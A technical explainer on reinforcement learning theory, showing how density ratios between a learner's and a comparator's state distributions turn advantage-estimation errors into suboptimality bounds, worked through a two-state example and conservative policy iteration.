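# How density ratios turn errors in advantage estimates into bounds on a policy's suboptimality

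## Policies, visited states and advantages

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. The program tries actions, estimates how good each one is, and shifts towards the better ones. Theorists want to know how far the resulting behaviour can fall short of the best behaviour, given the accuracy of those estimates. Many of their analyses face the difficulty that the estimates come from situations the program's own behaviour led to, while the shortfall depends on situations the best behaviour would lead to. The standard remedy, usually using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is to multiply the measured error by a coefficient built from a density ratio, which is the probability of a situation under one behaviour divided by its probability under another. This coefficient can be close to 1, extremely large or infinite,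 so a guarantee is of little use without knowing the coefficient's approximate size.

### A machine with two states

The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′|s, a) for each state s′ that may come next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model also includes a rule for where an episode starts and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. A policy gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s.

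*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) uses an example with two states, i and j, and two actions in each state, stay and cross. Crossing gives no reward, while staying gives a positive reward that is larger at j. Let the rewards for staying be 1 at i and 2 at j, let γ be 0.9, and let every episode start at i.

The learner, π, is the policy being trained, and the comparator, π*, is the policy it is measured against. The comparator is usually an optimal policy, which here crosses from i to j at once and stays there. The learner in this example stays at i, and would cross back to i if it were ever at j.

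The value V^π(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the policy π starts from s. At i the learner collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 1/(1−γ) = 10. At j it earns nothing for one step and then returns to i, so its value there is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The comparator's values, written V*, are 20 at j and 0.9 × 20 = 18 at i. Suboptimality is the comparator's expected return minus the learner's, here 18 − 10 = 8.

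Two more quantities describe single actions. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s once and following π from then on. The advantage is what that one action gains over the policy's own average:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

It follows that a policy's advantages, averaged over its own choice of actions, come to zero in every state. For the machine the numbers are these, with Q* and A* for the comparator:

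| State and action | Reward | Q^π | A^π | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 17.2 | −0.8 |
| i, cross | 0 | 8.1 | −1.9 | 18 | 0 |
| j, stay | 2 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 20 | 0 |
| j, cross | 0 | 9 | 0 | 16.2 | −3.8 |

In the second row, crossing from i is the right action, but its advantage for the learner is −1.9 because an advantage assumes that the learner returns to its own policy after one step, and at j that policy crosses straight back. So no single change of action at i is an improvement.

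The last definition concerns where a policy spends its time. The visitation distribution is

d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s),

where s_t is the state at step t. Jamieson, in the lecture *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, glosses it as the normalized discounted fraction of time that the policy spends in s; the factor 1−γ makes the fractions add up to 1. The learner spends all its time at i, so d^π(i) = 1 and d^π(j) = 0. The comparator is at i for the first step only, which gives d*(i) = 0.1 and d*(j) = 0.9.

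### The performance difference lemma

An exact identity ties these quantities together. For any two policies and any starting state s₀,

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a π*(a|s) A^π(s, a).

The comparator's return minus the learner's is 1/(1−γ) times the average of the learner's advantages over the states the comparator visits and the actions it takes there. Most authors cite Kakade and Langford (2002) for this identity. Their paper, *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, also introduced conservative policy iteration. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) describes it as one of the first references for the discounted case. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) also credit Howard's 1960 work for the identity.

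The proof is a telescoping sum. Let the comparator act from s₀ and produce the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, with rewards r₀, r₁, …. By the definition of the advantage, the expectation of A^π(s_t, a_t) equals the expectation of

r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t).

Multiply by γ^t and add up the steps from 0 to some finite m, as *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) does. Step t contributes +γ^{t+1}V^π(s_{t+1}), and step t+1 contributes the same term with a minus sign. Everything in between cancels, and what remains is

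E[Σ_{t≤m} γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t)] = E[Σ_{t≤m} γ^t r_t] + γ^{m+1} E[V^π(s_{m+1})] − V^π(s₀).

Rewards have an upper limit, so values do too, and the factor γ^{m+1} drives the middle term to zero as m grows. The sum of rewards tends to V*(s₀) because the comparator chose the actions. So the difference in return equals the discounted sum of the learner's advantages along the comparator's path. Grouping the terms by state gives state s a total discounted weight of Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s), which is d*(s)/(1−γ) by definition.

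*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives the same result by recursion, one step at a time. This is closer to the intuition in Kakade's thesis, where we turn the learner into the comparator by switching its action at the first step, then at the second, and so on, and add up the gain from each switch.

On the machine, the comparator's path is i, j, j, j, …. The learner's advantages along this path are −1.9 at the first step and 1.1 at every later step. Their discounted total is −1.9 + 1.1 × 9 = 8, which equals the suboptimality found above.

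The proof uses no approximations and does not require the comparator to be optimal. The factor 1/(1−γ) converts an average per step into a total over the effective horizon. Kakade and Langford scale all values by 1−γ to keep them in the same range as the rewards, but their lemma still has this factor because the scaling changes both sides equally. In problems with a fixed number of steps, a sum over the steps replaces the factor. The factor disappears when the goal is the long-run average reward, as in Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*.

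### The mirror image

Since the lemma holds for any two policies, they can trade places. Swapping them and changing the sign gives

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

The bracket is the negative of the comparator's advantage, that is, the amount the learner's action loses if the comparator takes over afterwards. The average is now over the learner's own states. On the machine, the learner is always at i and always stays, losing 0.8 per step, and 10 × 0.8 is again 8. The two forms give the same total, but the first attributes it to what the learner would do at j, a state it never visits, and the second to its failure to leave i.

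Authors often write the inner sum equivalently as Σ_a (π*(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q*(s, a). Viano and colleagues start from this form in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies it to language models that write code over several turns. This form suits both settings because a learner can always reach its own states by acting.

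The mirror form also yields a bound without a density ratio, which the University of Washington's *Homework 1* (2026) sets as an exercise. Suppose an estimate of Q* is off by at most ε for every state and action, and the learner is greedy, always taking the action with the highest estimate. The estimate for its chosen action is then at least as high as the estimate for the comparator's. Each of these two estimates may be wrong by ε, so the true loss in any state is at most 2ε, and the suboptimality is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

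The bound is hard to use for two reasons. First, it depends on Q*, which a learner cannot estimate from its own returns alone because Q* belongs to a policy that nobody has yet. A learner can estimate Q^π this way, and hence A^π, which is why so many algorithms depend on the first form. Second, the bound's condition must hold in every state.

### The mismatch

A learner that improves by trial collects its data by acting, so its states come from d^π, and it can check whether any action has a large advantage in those states. The first form of the lemma, however, contains the advantages in the states of d*. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch", and the machine shows how severe it can be. The learner is always at i, where the best advantage is 0, so the largest available advantage averaged over d^π is exactly 0. Its data therefore show no room for improvement, even though it earns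 10 and could earn 18.

The average advantage over the learner's states can be small while the suboptimality is large, even if the learner sometimes visits j. If the learner crosses from i with probability 0.01 and still always crosses back from j, its share of time at j rises to 0.0089. Staying at j then has an advantage of about 1.12 and staying at i one of about 0.02. The largest advantage in each state averages only 0.029 over d^π, because j has a weight of less than one per cent. If the comparator visited the same states as the learner, the lemma would cap the suboptimality at ten times that average, about 0.29, but the actual suboptimality is 8.19.

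Learning can make the imbalance worse. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, simulated the two-state machine under plain gradient ascent, which changes a policy in the direction that raises its average reward fastest and weights the change in each state by the time spent there. The initial policy stayed with probability 0.8 at i and 0.1 at j, so it spent roughly a fifth of its time at j. (The 2002 paper prints 0.9 for j, but that value doesn't produce the visit shares it reports.) Staying looked better than crossing in both states. The probability of staying rose faster at i, where the policy spent more time, so the policy visited j less and learning there slowed further. The share of time at j fell to 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stayed at about 1 for a long time.

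The problem quickly gets worse with more states. Kakade and Langford also describe a chain in which two actions lead left, one leads right, and the goal is at the right end. If the chain has length 50, a policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. This estimate is quite accurate in magnitude, but it doesn't indicate that the policy is good.

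With discounting, every policy spends some of its discounted time in each state where episodes can start. The first term of the sum that defines d^π is the starting distribution, μ, and the later terms are at least zero, so d^π(s) ≥ (1−γ)μ(s) for any policy. If one episode in ten started at j, the learner would spend at least one per cent of its discounted time there. With every episode starting at i, the lower bound at j is zero. Arda and Eryilmaz point out that long-run average reward provides no such bound, because the starting state has no effect in the long run. They therefore have to assume that every policy keeps returning to every state.

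### Why the errors are averages

If a learner knew its advantages to within ε in every state, its average error would be at most ε under any distribution, including d*, and the mismatch would not harm the estimates. Older theory for approximate dynamic programming, the family of methods that compute values by working backwards from later states to earlier ones, assumes a bound on the largest error.

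When there are too many states to list, the learner fits a function f(s, a) to returns observed at sampled states and relies on it to generalize. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) stress in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that statistical theory can then guarantee a small expected error under the distribution that supplied the samples, but not a small error at every input. Large errors can remain at rare states, which have little effect on the average, and at states outside the sample, which have no effect on the fit. Kakade's thesis describes this as a supervised learning problem in which the learner trains on one distribution of inputs and is tested on another, possibly unknown one. The test distribution here is the visitation distribution of an optimal policy.

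For the learner that crosses once in a hundred times, a thousand states sampled from d^π would include about nine visits to j. Suppose the fit is exact at i but returns zero for both actions at j, where the true advantage of staying is 1.12. Taking the larger of the two actions' errors in each state, its average error over d^π is 0.01, which most people would call excellent. Over d*, its average error is 1.0. The error at j is the same in both averages, but its weight is 0.0089 under d^π and 0.9 under d*, a density ratio of about 101.

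## The Cauchy–Schwarz step on a two-state example

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large the average error over the comparator's states can be, given the size of the error over the learner's states. To illustrate this with the two-state machine, we make the learner visit j a little more often. It still crosses back whenever it is at j, but now crosses from i with probability 0.123. It then spends a tenth of its discounted time at j, so d^π is 0.9 at i and 0.1 at j, while d* is still 0.1 at i and 0.9 at j. This learner earns 7.89, so its suboptimality is 18 − 7.89 = 10.11.

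### Estimated gain and estimation error

Let f(s, a) be an estimate of the learner's advantage. Adding and subtracting f in the performance difference lemma gives

(1−γ) · suboptimality = E_{d*,π*}[f(s, a)] + E_{d*,π*}[A^π(s, a) − f(s, a)],

where E_{d*,π*} is the average over the comparator's states and the actions it takes there. The average of f is the estimated gain, meaning what the comparator would gain per step if f were correct. The average of A^π − f is the estimation error.

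For this learner, crossing at i has an advantage of −1.50 and staying at j has an advantage of 1.29. The comparator's average advantage is 0.1 × (−1.50) + 0.9 × 1.29 = 1.011, and multiplying by 1/(1−γ) = 10 gives the suboptimality of 10.11. Now suppose that the estimate f is exact except for staying at j, where it is 0.3 too low, at 0.99. The estimated gain is then 0.741 and the estimation error is 0.27. Multiplying both by 10 shows that f accounts for about 7.4 of the suboptimality and leaves out the other 2.7.

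An algorithm has to keep the estimated gain small, and it can because it has f and can shift the policy towards actions where f is high. Conservative policy iteration and natural policy gradient do this in different ways, described in later sections. The rest of the step deals with the estimation error.

### From the comparator's states to the learner's

Write e(s) for the estimation error in state s, averaged over the comparator's actions there. Assume for now that the learner can measure this error in its own states, for instance by trying both actions wherever it goes. The sum to bound is Σ_s d*(s) e(s). Multiplying and dividing each term by d^π(s) gives

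Σ_s d*(s) e(s) = Σ_s d^π(s) · [d*(s)/d^π(s)] · e(s) = E_{d^π}[w(s) e(s)].

This is exact as long as the learner has a nonzero probability of visiting each state the comparator visits. If it never visits one of them, w is infinite there, and we cannot bound the error using data from d^π.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds for any two random quantities X and Y:

|E[XY]| ≤ √E[X²] · √E[Y²].

To prove it, divide X and Y by their root-mean-square sizes, √E[X²] and √E[Y²]. The square of the difference between the two scaled quantities cannot have a negative average. Expanding this square gives 2 minus twice the average product of the scaled quantities, so that product is at most 1. The same argument with the sum in place of the difference shows that it is at least −1. With w for X and e for Y,

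|E_{d*}[e]| ≤ √C₂ · √E_{d^π}[e²], where C₂ = E_{d^π}[w²].

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the learner's own states, which is what a least-squares fit tries to make small. The full bound is therefore

suboptimality ≤ 1/(1−γ) · (estimated gain + √C₂ · root-mean-square error).

The step works for any kind of error. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q⋆ Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same two lines to learning from a fixed dataset, with the dataset's distribution in place of d^π. There, e is the Bellman error, the amount by which a value estimate differs from the reward plus the discounted estimate one step later. The coefficient is the largest C₂ of any policy the algorithm might output, because the output isn't known in advance.

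Some proofs go on to turn the product into a sum. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) combines Cauchy–Schwarz with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which for any β > 0 gives

√(C · E[e²]) ≤ C/β + (β/4) · E[e²].

The two sides are equal when β = 2√(C/E[e²]). The sum is convenient in that analysis because the algorithm also uses β as a weight, so the squared-error terms can cancel.

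### How large C₂ is

Since d^π(s) w(s) = d*(s), one of the two factors of w in C₂ turns the average over d^π back into an average over d*:

C₂ = Σ_s d^π(s) w(s)² = Σ_s d*(s) w(s) = E_{d*}[w].

So C₂ is the average density ratio over the comparator's state visits, and it cannot exceed the worst-case ratio. On the machine, w is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 at i and 0.9/0.1 = 9 at j. Either formula gives C₂ ≈ 8.11, whose square root is about 2.85.

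The smallest possible value is 1, which C₂ takes when the two distributions are identical. Under d^π the ratio w always averages to 1, so C₂ − 1 is its variance. Statisticians call this variance the chi-squared divergence of d* from d^π:

χ² = E_{d^π}[(w − 1)²] = C₂ − 1.

On the machine, C₂ is only slightly below the worst-case ratio of 9 because the comparator spends nine tenths of its time at j, where the ratio is largest. The difference can be much greater if the comparator also seldom visits the badly covered states. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., with d*(k) = 2/3^k and d^π(k) = 3/4^k. The ratio (2/3)(4/3)^k grows without limit, so the worst-case ratio is infinite, but C₂ is 16/15, about 1.07. For this reason, *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), which proposes a way to train language models to reason, prefers the chi-squared divergence and warns that the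 worst-case ratio can give a much more pessimistic bound.

That paper prints the underlying inequality with χ² where C₂ = 1 + χ² stands above. This version can't hold for every error. If the two distributions are the same, χ² is zero, yet a constant error of 1 still averages 1. It does hold for errors that average to zero over the training distribution, as a centred form of the step makes clear. Let ē be the average error over d^π. Because w − 1 averages to zero, subtracting ē from the error changes nothing in

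E_{d*}[e] − ē = E_{d^π}[(w − 1)(e − ē)],

and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the right-hand side by √χ² times the standard deviation of e. *DARC* (2026), on choosing among language-model outputs under a limit on risk, uses this form to calculate how far an average reward can fall when the distribution shifts by a given χ².

If ē is zero, the factor drops from √C₂ to √χ². On the machine, this is a small reduction, from 2.85 to 2.67. The reduction is much larger when the learner is already close to the comparator. With C₂ = 1.01, for example, the uncentred factor is about 1 and the centred one is 0.1.

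### Two errors with the same bound

An error of 0.1 at i alone and an error of 0.3 at j alone have the same mean square over d^π, since 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 0.09 both equal 0.009. Least squares therefore gives no basis for choosing between them, even though their mean squares over d* are very different.

| | 0.1 at i, 0 at j | 0 at i, 0.3 at j |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error over d^π | 0.095 | 0.095 |
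| Cauchy–Schwarz bound (2.85 × the row above) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Mean absolute error over d^π | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Worst-case ratio bound (9 × the row above) | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| True average error over d* | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is nearly exact for the error at j and 27 times too large for the error at i. The bound is exact only when the error is proportional to w. Here w is 81 times larger at j than at i, so the most harmful error with a root-mean-square size of 0.095 is 0.2998 at j and 0.0037 at i. The error in the right-hand column is almost the same.

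Some error always reaches the bound, so a bound based only on the root-mean-square error cannot use a coefficient smaller than C₂. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of learning from fixed datasets, defines the coefficient as the largest value of (E_{d*}[e])² / E_{d^π}[e²] over all the errors a fit could make, with the dataset's distribution in the denominator. This maximum equals C₂ if the error can be any function.

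A fitted estimate can make only the errors its parameters allow. Suppose the fit has one parameter, which adds the same amount to the estimate in both states, and some value of it makes the estimate exact. The error is then equal at i and j, so its average over d* is the same as over d^π, and the coefficient is 1 even though w reaches 9.

Jiang and Xie give the general formula for linear fits, which multiply each of several numerical features of a state and action by a weight and add up the results. If φ is the list of features and Σ is the matrix of their average products under the data, the coefficient is at most

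E_{d*}[φ]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ E_{d*}[φ].

With one feature for each state, this is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1 = 8.11, which equals C₂. With fewer features than states, it is often much smaller, because the data need to cover only the comparator's *average* feature vector. They conclude that the step from an average to a root mean square "can be surprisingly loose sometimes".

Much of the bound's looseness comes from squaring the errors, which removes their signs. Errors of +0.09 at i and −0.01 at j average to exactly zero over d*, because 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9 × 0.01, but the bound is 0.24. Xie and Jiang regard this as a general weakness of methods that minimize squared error when the goal is a high return, which depends on plain averages.

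They propose an algorithm, MABO, that skips the squaring. It uses a second family of functions as candidates for w, weights the observed errors by each candidate, and picks the value estimate whose largest weighted average is smallest. On the machine, such a method could tell the two errors in the table apart, because weighting by the true ratio gives 0.01 for one and 0.27 for the other. They prove that if the second family consists of exactly the right ratios, the misfit term in MABO's guarantee is never larger than the corresponding term for a squared-error method. Such a family is hard to find because w depends on where policies go, which the learner doesn't know in advance. Extra functions that are not real ratios weaken the advantage.

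### The worst-case ratio and the mean absolute error

Many older guarantees avoid squares altogether. They replace w by its largest value and take it out of the average:

|E_{d^π}[w e]| ≤ (max w) · E_{d^π}[|e|].

When Agarwal and colleagues compare earlier methods, they list conservative policy iteration with a bound of this form. It handles the ratio more crudely, treating every error as if it had occurred in the worst-covered state, so it gives 0.81 for the error at i. For a constant error of 0.1 in both states, it gives 0.9 and Cauchy–Schwarz gives 0.28, while the true value is 0.1.

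However, the cruder bound uses the mean absolute error, which can be small enough to outweigh the larger coefficient when large errors are rare. Suppose that w is at most 2 everywhere and that f is exact except for an error of 1 in states where the learner spends one ten-thousandth of its time. The mean absolute error is 0.0001, so the cruder bound is 0.0002. The root-mean-square error is 0.01 and C₂ is at least 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is at least 0.01, which is fifty times larger. Cauchy–Schwarz tends to give the smaller bound when errors are small and widespread.

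Jiang and Xie use a mixture of the two in their main guarantee. They bound the squared error first,

E_{d*}[e²] ≤ (max w) · E_{d^π}[e²],

and then take the square root. For the average error this is never better than using C₂; the machine gives 3 × 0.095 = 0.285 instead of 0.270. But it also limits the *squared* error on the comparator's states, which C₂ does not. The error of 0.3 at j has a mean square of 0.081 over d* and 0.009 over d^π, a factor of exactly 9, so a bound with 8.11 would be false. A proof that needs squared errors under d* therefore needs the worst-case ratio or some restriction on the errors a fit can make.

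### What the ratio costs in samples

The root-mean-square error falls as the learner collects more data. In a well-behaved least-squares problem, each fitted parameter adds roughly σ²/n to the mean squared error, where n is the number of samples and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each observed return. With 10 parameters, σ = 1 and 10,000 samples, the mean squared error is about 10/10,000 = 0.001, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.032.

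With C₂ = 8.11, the error over d* could be as large as √8.11 × 0.032 ≈ 0.09. The lemma multiplies this by 1/(1−γ) = 10, so the error term contributes about 0.9 to the bound on suboptimality. If the samples had come from d*, C₂ would have been 1 and the contribution would have been 0.32.

To keep the contribution below a target ε, the learner needs

n ≥ C₂ · (number of parameters) · σ² / (ε² (1−γ)²).

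The number of samples required is proportional to C₂, not √C₂, because the bound contains √(C₂/n), so doubling C₂ has the same effect as halving n. For example, 10,000 samples from d^π give the same bound as about 1,230 from d*. Xie and Jiang prove a requirement of the same form for a squared-error method, with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions in place of the number of parameters.

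It is reasonable to ask whether the dependence on C₂ is real or only a product of the proof. A simple case suggests that it is real. Let the problem have ten states, one parameter for each, and the same C₂ of 8.11. The estimate for state s is an average of about n·d^π(s) observations, so its variance is 1/(n·d^π(s)). Errors in different states are independent, and the variance of their average over d* is

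Σ_s d*(s)² / (n·d^π(s)) = C₂/n.

The typical error over d* is therefore √(8.11/10,000) ≈ 0.028, which contributes about 0.28 to the suboptimality. The bound of 0.9 is too high by a factor of √10, because Cauchy–Schwarz allows for the unlikely case where the errors in all ten states are proportional to w. But C₂ appears in both the exact calculation and the bound.

The number of samples needed is proportional to the coefficient only if the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n. Agarwal and colleagues get that rate for least squares under extra conditions, but the guarantee for their basic algorithm, which fits by small gradient steps, shrinks only like 1/√n. At that slower rate, doubling the coefficient quadruples the number of samples needed. And if no setting of the parameters reproduces the true advantages, part of the error remains however many samples the learner collects. A permanent misfit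 of 0.032 would contribute 0.9 to the bound.

### Covering actions as well as states

So far the learner could measure the error at the comparator's action in every state it visited. If it only follows its own policy, it can't. The learner on the machine spends a tenth of its time at j but always crosses from there, so its data contain no example of staying, the one action that matters most. The ratio has to include actions:

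w(s, a) = w(s) · π*(a|s) / π(a|s).

At state j, the comparator stays with probability 1 and the learner stays with probability 0. The ratio w(j, stay) is therefore infinite, which makes C₂ infinite too, even though the ratio for states alone never exceeds 9.

One remedy is to pick actions uniformly at random in the sampled states. With two actions, each has probability one half in the data, and C₂ doubles to 16.2 because the comparator always takes a single action. With a hundred actions, C₂ would be 811. This is still far better than importance sampling, which reweights whole episodes by multiplying together the action ratios of all their steps. In Jiang and Xie's example, there are one state and two actions, the data come from random choices, and the target policy always takes the same action. The ratio is 2 for a state and action, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for an episode of ten steps.

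Many algorithms also need data that cover the learner's own actions, because they fit an action value q(s, a), an estimate of Q^π, and obtain the advantage by subtracting the average of q over the learner's actions. The error of the resulting advantage is the error of q at the comparator's action minus the average error of q at the learner's actions, both taken in the comparator's states. Agarwal and colleagues bound the two errors separately, which gives one square root for the comparator's states with the comparator's actions and another for the comparator's states with the learner's actions. On the machine with random actions, C₂ is 16.2 for each pair, so the total factor is 4.03 + 4.03 = 8.05, compared with 2.85 when only states counted. Agarwal and colleagues point out that fitting the advantage directly avoids having to convert q into an advantage.

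Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, keep the two errors together and apply Cauchy–Schwarz once. The weight on the error of q is then w(s) times the difference π*(a|s) − π(a|s), divided by the probability of the action in the data. On the machine with random actions this gives a factor of 5.7 instead of 8.05. In their own analysis the data come from the learner's policy, and the squared factor is

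E[(w(s, a) − w(s))²] = E[w(s, a)²] − E[w(s)²],

the C₂ for states and actions minus the C₂ for states alone. It is zero if the two policies choose the same actions, as it should be, because there is then no gain to estimate. It is still infinite if the learner never tries an action that the comparator takes in a state they both visit.

A proof that follows the policy through many updates may need even more coverage. In *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization and Linear Convergence*, Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini (2023) let the designer choose the distribution that supplies the data and assume one bound C on the second-moment ratio for four combinations of states and actions. Two pair the comparator's states with either the comparator's actions or the current learner's. The other two pair the next policy's states with either its own actions or the current learner's.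 The proof uses the last two pairs to show that an update cannot make the policy much worse. If ε is the mean squared error of the fit, the error term in the final guarantee is 2(1 + ν)√(Cε)/(1−γ), where ν is the worst-case ratio between the comparator's state distribution and the learner's at any iteration. If ν is 9, the factor 2(1 + ν) is 20.

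## Conservative policy iteration and the worst-case ratio

Replacing the density ratio with its largest value is the older way to move an average from the learner's states to the comparator's. Kakade and Langford used it in 2002 to analyse conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that changes its policy in small steps and starts its training episodes in states the designer picks. They proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of updates wherever the episodes start. But the final policy's quality depends on the starting states through a worst-case ratio.

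They multiply all values and advantages by 1−γ, so returns lie between 0 and the largest reward, R. In the two-state machine, the original learner stays at i and would cross back from j. On this scale, it earns 1 and the comparator earns 1.8, so the suboptimality is 0.8.

### Restarts and the greedy chooser

The algorithm needs a restart distribution μ from which it can draw a starting state at any time. This requires less access to the environment than a full model would give, but much more than a single unbroken stream of experience. A simulator can provide this access by loading a saved state, but restarting this way is usually impossible for a robot in the field.

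The learner's visitation distribution when episodes start from μ is d^π_μ. If half of the machine's training episodes start at i and half at j, then d^π_μ is 0.95 at i and 0.05 at j, because the learner leaves j after one step. Staying at j has an advantage of 0.11, so the learner can now find an improvement in the data that it could not find when every episode started at i.

The policy advantage of a candidate policy π′ is the average, over d^π_μ, of the learner's advantages for the actions π′ takes. Its largest possible value is

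OPT = E_{d^π_μ}[max_a A^π(s, a)],

which is 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.0055 on the machine. An ε-greedy policy chooser is any procedure that takes the learner's policy and μ and returns a π′ whose policy advantage is at least OPT − ε.

Ordinary regression can supply such a chooser by fitting a function f(s, a) to the learner's advantages. Let e(s) be the largest absolute error of f over the actions in state s, and let π′ take the action with the highest f. That action's true advantage is at least its f value minus e(s). Its f value is at least that of the truly best action, which is at least max_a A^π(s, a) − e(s). So π′ loses at most 2e(s) in state s. If e averages at most ε/2 over d^π_μ, the average loss is at most ε, as the definition requires.

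### The mixture update

Switching to π′ outright can be harmful. It chooses well on average in the states the learner visits now, but following it may lead to other states where it chooses badly. Kakade and Langford therefore mix the two policies:

π_new = (1−α) π + α π′.

At each step, the new policy takes an action from π′ with probability α and otherwise acts as before. Let 𝔸 be the policy advantage of π′, and let M be the largest size, in any state, of the average advantage of its actions. They prove that the return from μ rises by at least

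α/(1−γ) · (𝔸 − 2αγM / (1−γ(1−α))).

With probability (1−α)^t, the new policy has taken no action from π′ before step t of an episode, and its states at that step then have the same distribution as the old policy's. Otherwise, its state distribution can be arbitrary, but the average advantage of π′ differs by at most 2M from its average over the old policy's states. The loss at step t is therefore at most 2αM(1 − (1−α)^t), and summing these bounds with weights γ^t gives the second term.

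When α is small, this penalty is about 2α²γM/(1−γ)². Halving α halves the gain but quarters the penalty, so if 𝔸 is positive, a small enough α always gives an improvement. Since M is at most R, setting α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a rise of at least 𝔸²/(8R).

The guaranteed steps can be tiny. On the machine, R is 2 and the best π′ stays in both states, so α is about 0.00007 and the guaranteed rise is about 0.000002. Switching to π′ completely would raise the average return from 0.95 to 1.5 when starting from μ. Scherrer and Geist (2014), in *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration*, say the algorithm has strong guarantees but is slow in general, and suggest choosing the step size by line search.

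The guarantee covers the return from μ, not from the true starting state. If the learner stays at i, what it learns about j doesn't change its return from i. Crossing from i has a positive advantage only when the learner stays at j more than about 70 per cent of the time. Kakade and Langford suggest mixing some of the true starting distribution into μ so that the true return might rise earlier.

### The stopping rule

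The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Call the chooser to get π′.
2. Estimate the policy advantage of π′ to within ε/3.
3. Stop and return π if the estimate is below 2ε/3.
4. Otherwise, mix in π′, setting α as above from the estimate minus ε/3.

For the second step, the learner starts an episode from μ and follows π, stopping at each step with probability 1−γ. The state where it stops is a draw from d^π_μ. There it takes a uniformly random action, then follows π again to estimate that action's value. Averaging over roughly R²/ε² such episodes is accurate enough, ignoring a logarithmic factor and a factor of the number of actions squared.

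If the estimate is at least 2ε/3, the true policy advantage is at least ε/3, and the update raises the return from μ by at least (ε/3)²/(8R) = ε²/(72R). That return can't exceed R, so the algorithm makes at most 72R²/ε² calls to the chooser. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 7,200. When the algorithm stops, the policy advantage of π′ is below ε. That advantage is within ε of the largest possible, OPT, so OPT is below 2ε. These bounds hold with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is the accepted chance that some estimate is too inaccurate.

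The number of calls and the number of episodes per call both grow like 1/ε², so the total number of episodes grows roughly like 1/ε⁴. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (2022) lowers this to about 1/ε³, but its guarantee of near-optimal performance still depends on how well μ covers the state space.

The improvement guarantee relies on measuring the policy advantage with fresh episodes. Many later algorithms use fitted values instead, and errors in the fit can cause an update to worsen the policy. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) restores a guarantee for each step by constraining the fitted values to lie below the true ones.

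### The final guarantee

Suppose the algorithm has stopped at a policy with OPT < ε. (For the rule above, replace ε by 2ε.) Write g(s) for the largest advantage in state s. It is never negative, because the learner's advantages average to zero over its own actions. By the performance difference lemma,

(1−γ) · suboptimality = Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a π*(a|s) A^π(s, a) ≤ Σ_s d*(s) g(s).

Here d* is the comparator's visitation distribution from the true starting states. Multiplying and dividing by d^π_μ(s), and then replacing the ratio by its largest value, gives

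Σ_s d*(s) g(s) ≤ max_s [d*(s)/d^π_μ(s)] · OPT.

The replacement is valid because g is never negative. It follows that

suboptimality ≤ ε/(1−γ) · max_s d*(s)/d^π_μ(s) ≤ ε/(1−γ)² · max_s d*(s)/μ(s).

The second inequality uses the lower bound d^π_μ(s) ≥ (1−γ)μ(s), which follows from discounting. Kakade and Langford's main text states this bound correctly, but their source file reverses it in the proof and in the remark that follows. The reversed version can't hold in every state, since the left side sums to 1 and the right side to 1−γ. Scherrer and Geist reprove the result with the inequality in the correct direction and for any comparator, optimal or not.

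On the machine, the ratio of d* to d^π_μ is 0.9/0.05 = 18 at j, so the first bound is 0.0055 × 10 × 18 = 0.99. The ratio of d* to μ is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the second bound is also 0.99. The true suboptimality is 0.8. The difference of 0.19 arises at i. The proof uses the largest advantage there, which is 0, but the action the comparator takes has an advantage of −0.19.

The first factor 1/(1−γ) comes from the lemma. The second factor allows for a learner that immediately leaves the states drawn from μ, in which case only a share 1−γ of its discounted time is guaranteed to follow μ. The machine's learner leaves j immediately, so the two bounds agree. If the learner stayed in both states, d^π_μ would equal μ, and the second bound would be ten times the first.

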